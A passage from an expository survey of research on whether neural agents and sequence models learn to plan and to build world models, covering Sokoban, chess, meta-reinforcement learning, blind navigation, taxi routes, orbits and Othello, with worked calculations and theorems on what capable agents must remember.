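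The agent therefore meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, since it drops routes that won't work and its plan guides its actions. It only partly meets the stricter definition of search. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They note that its goal differs slightly from the training reward, because its path channels don't represent the cost of a step. The difference is harmless here, but it supports Turner's view that a trained agent's objective need not be the reward it was trained on.

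### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports related evidence from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but the researchers studied the network alone, using puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. The network's activity represented later moves in the solution. Replacing the activity on the squares where those moves would end had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

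They tested only one line of play at a time, so they didn't claim that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) traces some failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

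Leela is weaker evidence than DRC that planning emerges from reward, because DRC had no search to imitate. Leela's network, like MuZero's policy, learns to match moves that a tree search has already chosen. Training therefore pushes it to reproduce the results of looking ahead, and the only surprise is that the network does some of the looking ahead itself.

### How much did the design contribute?

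DRC has no built-in rules of Sokoban, but its structure suits the game. Its memory has the same layout as the board, neighbouring squares influence each other, and the network applies the same computation at every square. It therefore doesn't have to learn separately for each square that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Repeating the same layers also gives the network a built-in way to extend a route. This structure would help much less in a game where moves jumped between distant squares.

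The comparisons by Guez and colleagues partly support this doubt. An LSTM with the same number of layers and ticks but no grid solved 74% of levels, while DRC solved 99%. But a suitable structure wasn't enough by itself. The value iteration network, whose designers modelled it on a planning algorithm for grids, solved only 56%. *Looped Actor* (2026) makes a similar distinction between networks with a built-in planning procedure and those, like DRC, that repeat a block of layers and learn what to use it for.

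Memory between moves also matters. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar Sokoban networks with and without this memory, using one tick per move and about the same amount of computation. With the smallest compute budget, networks with memory did best with four layers, while those without it needed eight and still scored much lower. Anokhin and colleagues then used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare a two-layer and a four-layer network, both with memory. The four-layer network began with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well, so it seems to keep planning while the agent moves.

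Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory, and preliminary evidence from a DRC agent in a simplified *Pac-Man*. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The detailed account of the mechanism covers only DRC agents in Sokoban, and other networks may have learned something quite different.

### A transition model, or rules for extending paths?

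The plan extension kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, and the negative numbers at walls encode where a push is impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as parts of a transition model, which is fair. These parts also belong to an implicit world model, because no one designed them or trained the network to make predictions.

A complete model of Sokoban would predict the whole next board from any board and move, including where the agent ends up and whether a second box is blocking the first. The kernels instead extend one box's route at a time, from squares that matter for filling the targets. The agent's change of plan at the blocked corridor suggests that it also predicts some effects of one push on later ones. But it might do this with learned exceptions to its rules for drawing routes, and how it handles such cases is still unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't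 label 21 of the channels, or explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the agent's plan for no good reason.

One way to test whether DRC has a general model of the game would be to give it a different goal, such as gathering the boxes in the middle of the room. A planner with a general model could use the same predictions for the new task. DRC plans its routes backwards from targets and was never trained on another kind of goal, so it might predict the effect of every push and still be unable to use those predictions here. Its training reward requires only a model good enough to fill targets. Like MuZero's value-equivalent model, such a model can leave out much of the game and still support successful planning.

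## Agents whose memory comes to model the task

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board before every move, so it can use its memory for planning. In most environments an agent can't see everything, so it has to estimate what is hidden and keep that estimate up to date. Suppose a robot sees an open door and then goes into another room. Each minute, there is a 10% chance that a draught blows the door shut, and once shut it stays shut. After five minutes the door is still open with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. After seven minutes the probability is 48%, and a longer route that avoids the door may be better.

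An exact estimate of this kind is a belief, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to every state. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o|s')\sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum contains the transition function, so an agent needs the information in a world model to update its belief correctly, even if it never looks ahead. But for a single task, a simpler rule may be enough. If the robot should use the door only when it is more likely open than shut, it can choose correctly by checking whether it saw the door open within the last six minutes. A robot that learns this rule has learned one consequence of the 10% figure, but not the figure itself. Training for reward under partial observability could produce either a memory that maintains the belief or one that only supports a simpler rule.

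### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use a short game, the two-step task, to distinguish model-based from model-free learners by their choices. In the version described in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet (a common transition) but sometimes to the other planet (a rare transition). The player may find a reward on arrival.

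*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used an abstract form of the game. In terms of rockets, A flies to the red planet 75% of the time and to the blue one 25%, and B does the reverse. One planet gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The more rewarding planet stays the same for an episode of ten trips, but the player doesn't know which one it is.

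Suppose the player takes B, lands on the red planet by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits B. If both rockets started with a score of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, B's score rises to 0.75 and the learner takes B again. A model-based learner calculates that the red planet is now 90% likely to be the good one. A visit there is worth $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$, and a visit to the blue planet 0.18. Rocket A is therefore worth $0.75\times0.82 + 0.25\times0.18 = 0.66$ and B 0.34, so this learner switches to A.

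| Result of the first trip, in rocket B | Model-free learner | Value of B | Value of A | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue planet (common), reward | takes B again | 0.66 | 0.34 | takes B again |
| Red planet (rare), reward | takes B again | 0.34 | 0.66 | switches to A |
| Blue planet (common), no reward | switches to A | 0.34 | 0.66 | switches to A |
| Red planet (rare), no reward | switches to A | 0.66 | 0.34 | takes B again |

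The model-free column assumes a learner that credits the final reward directly to the first choice, which one-step Q-learning doesn't do.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave people an earlier version of the task and found a mix of both patterns in their choices. In that version, each rocket reached its usual planet 70% of the time, the player chose again on arrival, and the chances of reward drifted between 25% and 75%. In simulations reported in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning won no more reward in that version than model-free learning. The choice of rocket often makes little difference there. If the best options on the two planets give a reward 60% and 50% of the time, the right rocket wins on 57% of trips and the wrong one on 53%. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the figures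 are 70% and 30%, so training much more strongly rewards a policy that takes the transitions into account.

### Learning with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this task with a model-free policy-gradient method. The network received the current state, its last action and the last reward as inputs. Every episode started with an empty memory and a new random choice of the good planet. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could adapt to a new episode only through its memory. Its choices still followed the model-based pattern. When the researchers withheld the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

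This is called meta-reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm changes the weights over thousands of episodes, and the network's activity comes to run a second, faster learning procedure, which can be quite different from the slow one. In another task, an episode consisted of five pulls on any of eleven levers. One lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the informative lever first, giving up some immediate reward, and then to pull the best lever four times. That strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other levers one by one until the best is found.

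The two-step result is weaker evidence of planning than it appears, even though the network's weights were frozen. A reward on the red planet, or a failure on the blue one, multiplies the odds that red is the good planet by nine, and the opposite outcomes divide them by nine. An optimal player therefore has to remember only one number, the count of outcomes favouring red minus the count favouring blue, and choose rocket A when it is positive and rocket B when it is negative. That player shows the model-based pattern without working out where a rocket will go. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so training could build the link between planets and rockets into the weights. Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern has other explanations. A harder test would swap the rockets' usual destinations between episodes, so that the network had to learn the transitions too.

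*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) explains the behaviour as an effect of partial observability. The agent can't observe which task it is in, so training turns its memory into an estimator of the task. This fits an earlier finding that such an agent behaves much the same when it also receives beliefs computed by a separate network. The explanation also implies that the estimator may fail outside the tasks it trained on, as when a navigation agent has to walk backwards. Partial observability doesn't guarantee a good estimator, though. On the Alchemy benchmark, an agent of this type that wasn't told the current task during training did about as well as random play.

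In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, and their model again showed model-based behaviour in the two-step task. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later evidence for this proposal. In a task where the rewarded option keeps switching, learning from one session to the next depended on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there.

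### Finding the way without sight

An agent crossing an unfamiliar house has to remember far more than the single number needed for the two planets. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their position and heading relative to the start. Each agent had to reach given coordinates in a virtual copy of a real house. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its network was a standard LSTM with no map-like structure. Agents were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there, and they trained for about two billion steps.

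In houses it had never entered, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Without memory it almost always failed, and its performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking. It scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with directness, where 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest path. An agent using a hand-written rule, to walk towards the goal and follow any wall it hit, scored 46%, even when it was told which way to turn at each wall.

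The agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when a forward step failed to move it as usual. A linear probe detected collisions from its memory with 98% accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96%. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths there and failed completely in other houses. That agent had nothing new to learn during a run, so it did not need a memory of the walls.

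To look for maps, the researchers trained another network to draw the floor plan near the agent's path from its final memory. The drawings were rough, overlapping the true plans by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same paths. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area that either plan covers, so if each plan covers 100 squares, 32.5% means that they share about 49. The decoder also had several layers and had learned what houses look like, so it could draw a corridor's second wall even if the agent had never touched it. Li and colleagues want a simple decoding function for this reason, and by their standard the evidence for a stored floor plan is weaker than the evidence for stored collisions.

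The shortcuts give better evidence that the memory is useful. After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to start with such memories, and gave it the same start and goal. The second agent scored 85.0% for directness and often cut across floor that the first had never visited. It scored 13 percentage points higher than second agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory, which are the fairest comparisons. The copied memory helped just as much on the journey from the goal back to the start.

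Some of this gain comes from forgetting. The first agents often went down a dead end and came back, averaging 0.95 such detours per run, each about 100 steps long. Decoders had more trouble recovering the agents' positions during a detour than at other times. A memory without the detours contains a shorter route, which an agent could follow without comparing alternatives. Forgetting doesn't explain the new paths across unvisited floor as easily. In either case, the second agent took the shortcuts, after its own training in how to use the memory, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first agent used the memory to plan.

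A floor plan is nearly a transition function, because a forward step succeeds unless a wall is in the way. The agents' memory therefore holds a partial world model of the house, limited to the areas that mattered for the journey. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect those agents had easier solutions available, which fits the idea that an agent stores information it can't get from its sensors when needed.

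### Filling in missing frames

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, created partial observability on purpose by hiding most frames from the agent, a method they called observational dropout. With probability $p$, the agent sees the real observation. Otherwise it sees the output of an internal network $M$:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = M(\hat{o}_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ is the observation the agent received at the previous step, real or generated. The policy can't distinguish the two. The researchers trained $M$ and the policy together for reward alone, and never compared the output of $M$ with the frame it replaced. If $p$ is 10%, nine generated frames separate two real ones on average, so $M$ has to produce output the policy can act on.

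In a task where the agent must swing a pole upright on a cart and balance it, agents that saw a tenth of the frames still succeeded. At 5%, they succeeded about half the time. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the model $M$ and moved them to the real task. The better policies swung the pole up but could balance it only briefly. In one of these models, the pole came to rest at a slant. This error did little harm during the original training, because balancing is easy for an agent that sees an occasional real frame, while swinging the pole up takes a long series of well-timed moves.

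Models learned at a $p$ of about 3% to 5% were the best for training new policies. When the agent saw most frames, it didn't need $M$, and $M$ didn't learn the dynamics. Freeman and colleagues also trained a network of the same size directly to predict the next observation, and some of the models that emerged from reward were better for training policies than this network. The advantage disappeared when they made the directly trained network ten times as wide.

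The other tasks produced similar gaps. In a grid where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a typical $M$ predicted the view correctly after moves down or right but not after moves up or left. Moving down and right was enough to collect apples. In a car-racing game, agents drove well with 70% of the frames missing. Their models predicted how steering would shift the car on the road and sometimes predicted bends, but mostly left out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

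The design contributed a good deal to these results. The researchers had given $M$ the inputs and outputs of a transition model, and they usually kept the policy too small to decode an arbitrary signal. In the grid, a version of $M$ that treated every square alike did better than a more flexible version with nine times as many parameters, whose outputs the researchers couldn't interpret. Reward trained $M$ to predict, but the design had made prediction the easiest way for $M$ to help. The agent also used $M$ only to estimate the present, never to compare the results of several possible actions.

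### Bets that memory has to support

These experiments don't show whether a capable agent could have succeeded with a different kind of memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that for certain tasks it couldn't. The paper also extends Richens and colleagues' theorem for fully observed environments, but its main results concern partial observability.

The tasks are bets about the future. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that may follow, such as bumping into a wall within three steps. Given its history of observations and actions, the agent bets for or against the event, and the actions then go ahead. Let $p$ be the event's probability given that history, and $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ its distance from a coin toss. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, measured as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is

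$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets against it 20% of the time. It wins with probability $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$. The best agent wins with probability 0.8, so the regret is 15%, which matches the formula.

Average regret therefore limits how often the agent can make the worse bet when one outcome is clearly more likely. If its average regret is 3%, and half the tests have probabilities of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, it makes the worse bet in those tests at most 8% of the time. The agent may act at random and do badly on some tests, because only the average counts. Nayebi assumes that the tests include both clearly likely and clearly unlikely events, because otherwise an agent that always bet the same way could succeed without having learned anything about the events.

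Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet with the same probabilities, so making the right bet more likely after one history makes the wrong bet more likely after the other. Its average regret over the pair is 37.5%, however it bets. If the evaluation contains many such pairs, an agent with low regret must have different memories for the two histories in a pair. Unlike Wentworth's argument from stored information, this argument doesn't assume perfect decisions or minimal storage.

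As with the coin in the earlier example, an agent that bets at even odds needs to know only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probabilities themselves, an observer offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

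$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. A regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

None of the agents described above had to make such bets, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the argument about shared memories carries over to the two-step task. The player faces the same choice of rockets after a reward on the red planet as after a failure there, but the better rocket depends on which occurred. A player with the same memory after both outcomes must often choose badly after one of them. Nayebi stresses that memory must preserve only the distinctions that the tasks test.

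### A fork in two versions of the same world

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that pursues various goals in an environment with several hidden versions, called domains. The domain stays fixed for an episode, and nobody tells the agent which one it is in. Their theorem concerns a state that good policies reach in two domains but where, for some goal, no action is right in both.

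Let $\rho$ be the least probability that a good policy reaches this state, $t$ the time when it does so, and $g$ the value lost by choosing wrongly there. If the agent's total value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for every goal and domain, the distributions of its memory in the two domains must differ by at least

$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\epsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

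on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If each fraction is 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8, and an observer who sees the memory could name the domain correctly 90% of the time.

A further theorem shows that if the values of many one-step goals can be worked out from the agent's memory, an observer can also recover approximate transition probabilities for the agent's current state, much as P-learning recovers them from Q-values. This result is stronger, but so is its assumption, since being able to value so many one-step outcomes is already close to knowing the transitions.

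The researchers tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at the top or the bottom, and in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. They trained six kinds of agent with Q-learning, eight times each. They then used a linear probe to try to read the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork, and a small network to try to predict the next state from that activity and the chosen action. The baseline always predicts the most common next state.

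| Agent | Success | Domain read correctly after the first visit | Prediction errors at the fork (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Short record of recent states and actions | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |
| Told the domain, no memory | 100% | not tested | 0% (50%) |
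| Told the domain, recurrent | 78% | not tested | 0% (52%) |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any of the four agents that had to infer the domain. The corridor gives no clue about the vertical actions, so an agent has to try one. For agents with memory, the probe identified the domain almost perfectly once they had entered an arm and come back. Lack of information doesn't account for all the failures. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by guessing, and even the recurrent agent that knew the domain succeeded only 78% of the time.

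ForkWorld doesn't meet the theorem's assumption about performance. Yamin and colleagues measure the agent against the best policy for each domain, which goes straight to the goal and passes the fork once. An agent that doesn't know the domain must guess on that visit. Its memory can't yet differ between the domains, so the theorem implies that its value can't be close enough to the best. The separation on later visits illustrates the theorem's reasoning but isn't an instance of it. A corridor with a sign identifying the domain would fit better, because an agent that remembered the sign could choose correctly the first time. The blind navigators don't meet the assumption for the same reason, since no agent can take the shortest path through a house whose walls it hasn't found yet. Nayebi avoids this problem in his bets by comparing the agent with the best choice possible given the same history.

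The prediction results also go beyond what the theorem covers, because the agents trained on only two goals rather than a wide set of one-step goals. Their memories still improved predictions, by 63% for the recurrent agent that saw only states.

Neither paper's argument requires the memory to be a compact model, since a complete recording of everything the agent has seen and done would also distinguish every pair of histories. In ForkWorld, the most successful agent without access to the domain was one whose designers gave it a short record of its latest states and actions as an input. Training only had to teach that agent's network how to respond to the record. For the blind navigators, training also had to determine what the memory would keep, and the memory ended up retaining information about walls but not detours.

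## Systems that perform well without an accurate model

The blind navigators had a rough map in memory because they needed one to cross an unfamiliar house. Many tasks can be done with less. Some robots work without any map, and some neural networks give almost perfect directions through a city even though the street map those directions imply could not exist. Such systems are the best evidence against the idea that every capable system comes to model its environment.

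### Robots without a map

In the 1980s, most roboticists expected a robot to build a description of its surroundings, plan with it, and then move. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that skip the first two steps. Their control systems consist of layers that run in parallel, each connecting the sensors directly to the motors. One layer might turn the robot away from anything close while another makes it wander. Brooks stresses that there is no central system, so nothing combines what the layers sense into a map. Competing behaviours alone produce the robot's movements, although an observer may see a purpose in them.

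The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices and could stop and go round anyone who stepped in front of them. In a 1993 account archived by Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, the builders describe adding layers step by step to robots weighing from 50 grams to 50 kilograms.

Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks where it is going has current information even after somebody moves a chair and makes a stored map out of date. But looking helps only if the robot can see what it needs to know. In the ring of rooms, the closed door can't be seen from the starting point, so a robot that responds only to what it senses there has no reason to turn towards C.

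Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often attacked his paper for advocating no representation at all, a reading he rejected.

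### Directions without a street map

Brooks left the map out on purpose. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether neural networks learn a map by themselves when their task depends on one. It used transformers that learned to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or east, based on the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The networks learned to predict the next direction and never saw the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

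One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three did very well by the usual measures. Almost 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time. The shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97% of the new journeys in its test. It can't have done this by memorising whole routes, because there are about 21 million pairs of start and destination, and it had trained on at most 2.9 million.

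Making legal moves is weaker evidence of a model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test goes beyond the next move and checks whether a network recognizes that two routes can continue in the same ways if they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed 50% of the time.

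The researchers also drew a street map from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. When a route used a street that doesn't exist, their program added whichever street let it follow as much of the remaining route as possible. The map contained streets that left an intersection towards the north-west but ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were probably not just occasional slips.

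To see whether this mattered in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal direction that kept the destination within reach. The table gives the share of journeys that the networks completed legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
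| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about two-thirds of such routes have no detour, which is close to the 69% that the network completed. Almost any detour therefore seems to have made the network fail. The random-walk network was trained on much more varied routes and performed far better with detours.

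### Predicting orbits without gravity

A city has thousands of arbitrary details, but a single short law governs the motion of a planet round its sun. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

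A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals, learned to predict the next position very accurately. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

To test how the network generalised, the researchers then retrained it on 100 simple functions of mass, distance and speed, with 100 examples of each. If it already worked with these quantities, it should need only a few examples to learn each function. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

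The network did no better on gravity. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance and the mass of the sun. A simple method given the true masses, positions and speeds led to Newton's law in all five samples.

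Two replies appeared in 2026. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the retraining destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment with the network's weights fixed, training a linear probe to read the force from its activity. In 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fully retrained network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy.

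Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the network's data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. When their network received only the last two positions, a linear probe accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force. When it received 100 positions, it represented the force less precisely but encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and its predictions were more accurate.

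The original network may therefore have had a good model of a different kind. Fitting an ellipse predicts a planet's next position very well. Vafa and colleagues' result is better evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the ability to answer new questions about the same world. The probe doesn't remove this worry, because a network can encode the force without using it.

### Rules that work in familiar cases

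The taxi and orbit results suggest that a network may rely on a collection of local rules, each of which works in familiar cases, instead of a world model. Suppose a network has learned that to reach the station from a certain hotel, a taxi goes nine blocks south and then turns east. The network can use this rule to give the right directions without tracking the taxi's position. But if a detour takes the taxi one block north, going nine blocks south leaves it one block short of the turn, and following the rule then means turning east onto a street that may not exist.

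Another rule might cover journeys from the west. Thousands of these rules could give nearly perfect directions on ordinary routes and still imply inconsistent street locations, because training rarely tests the rules against each other. That would explain why the shortest-route network treated the same intersection differently depending on the route it had taken there.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on the board game Othello contain a model of the board or a collection of rules like this. Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained networks on lists of moves without showing them the board or telling them the rules. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from the networks' activity. Karvonen, Rager and others later examined the computations inside an Othello network and described them as a "bag of heuristics".

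The training games make a large difference. Vafa and colleagues (2024) compared two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificial games. Both had passed the usual tests. When two openings led to the same board, the network trained on artificial games predicted consistent continuations 98% of the time, while the championship network almost never did. With a 10% chance of a forced random move at each turn, the network trained on artificial games still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network. Championship players probably avoid most of the strange positions that occur in artificial games, so a network can learn to predict their moves without learning rules for those positions.

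The 2025 paper contains evidence for both sides. When the researchers retrained Othello networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced boards that had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. These networks seem to have learned as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. But what they learned was also useful for other tasks. A transformer trained on Othello moves could then learn to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

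The two descriptions can both be true, because many local rules can together keep track of a board. Such a network's model would be reliable only where its rules agreed.

### How little one goal reveals

A network that predicts moves has to get every move right, whereas an agent with a single goal may need to know very little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much its choices reveal. Their observer knows that the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, but considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. If some states bring more reward than others, the information gained about the environment is exactly

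$$I = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

The proof relies on symmetry. An optimal policy picks one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns every environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the result. Learning which policy is optimal leaves only $1/m^n$ of the possible environments, so it provides $\log_2 m^n$ bits of information.

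In the earlier lamp example, learning which of the two buttons works better rules out half of all possible pairs of probabilities, which gives one bit of information. But each probability could still be almost anything. The result is therefore compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem on immediate goals.

An environment with 20 states and five actions, the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, has $20\times5\times19 = 1{,}900$ independent probabilities. The optimal policy for one goal provides about 46 bits of information about all of them together. Recording only whether each probability is above or below a threshold would take 1,900 bits.

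Many real tasks require even less, because the formula assumes that the agent acts optimally in every state. In the ring of rooms, an agent that always begins at the start can reach the goal with three correct choices. Once it has settled on that route, its choices in C, D and E don't affect its reward, so it doesn't need to learn where those rooms lead. It may still encode more information than its choices reveal, as the Q-learner did in its values.

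### What long training may erase

A network may also learn more than its task requires and later lose the excess. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, an agent that found it would need no other knowledge of the game, and further training wouldn't reward it for keeping any. Even in ordinary Othello, a perfect player needs only a best move for each position it reaches. Chess programs play endings with a few pieces perfectly by looking up the correct result for each position in a table, without using any general concepts of chess. Long training on one task could leave an agent with only a value-equivalent model, which omits whatever doesn't affect the values.

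Internò and colleagues found that narrow retraining weakened what their orbit network had already learned. The retraining examples all had a sun of the same mass. Afterwards, the parts of the network that changed most represented speed and distance less clearly than before, but mass just as clearly. This was harmful because the force depends on distance.

Such losses aren't inevitable. Engineers usually stop training large networks long before they reach a perfect policy, and a large network has room for knowledge it doesn't currently need. Different networks can also follow the same optimal policy, some by using a model and others by using rules of thumb. Knowledge is more likely to disappear when engineers train a small, fast network to copy only the actions of a large one.

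### Do these failures contradict the theorems?

The taxi network trained on shortest routes usually failed after a single detour, so it lacked the broad competence that Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes. If broad success requires an accurate model, a system with a poor model should fail at something, and the detours revealed such a failure. The taxi results are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they refute the common assumption that excellent performance on ordinary cases implies an accurate model.

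The random-walk network is a harder case, because it completed 97% of its journeys when each step had a 50% chance of a detour, yet its routes implied an impossible map. But it wasn't broadly competent either, since about a fifth of its routes were invalid when Vafa and colleagues chose starts and destinations at random from all of Manhattan.

The network's 50% score on the test with two routes to the same intersection may also make its model look worse than it was. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route, and counted the pair as a failure if the network gave any step in them too low a probability after the second. If continuations average 50 steps, each pair tests 1,500 steps, and a network that made independent errors on one step in 2,000 would fail on about half the pairs. However, the implied map suggests that this network's errors were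 not independent.

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks learned to predict sequences, not to earn reward, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents. Unlike an agent that learns by trial and error, the taxi networks never had to recover from their own wrong turns during training, and they received no penalty for failing to arrive. The orbit network had no actions to choose, so it could not learn what actions do. Training for reward might produce better models by making agents deal with their own mistakes. It might also produce worse ones, because an agent only needs to model what affects its reward, while a sequence predictor has to account for every step.

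The earlier agents trained by reward include examples of both. The Sokoban agent could plan around a new wall, but the blind navigator trained in a single house was useless in any other house.

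## Language-model agents trained by reward alone

Agents built on large language models learn first by predicting sequences, as the taxi networks did, and then from reward, as the Sokoban agent did. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. Developers then let it type commands, click on web pages or call other programs, and train it further by rewarding it for finishing tasks.

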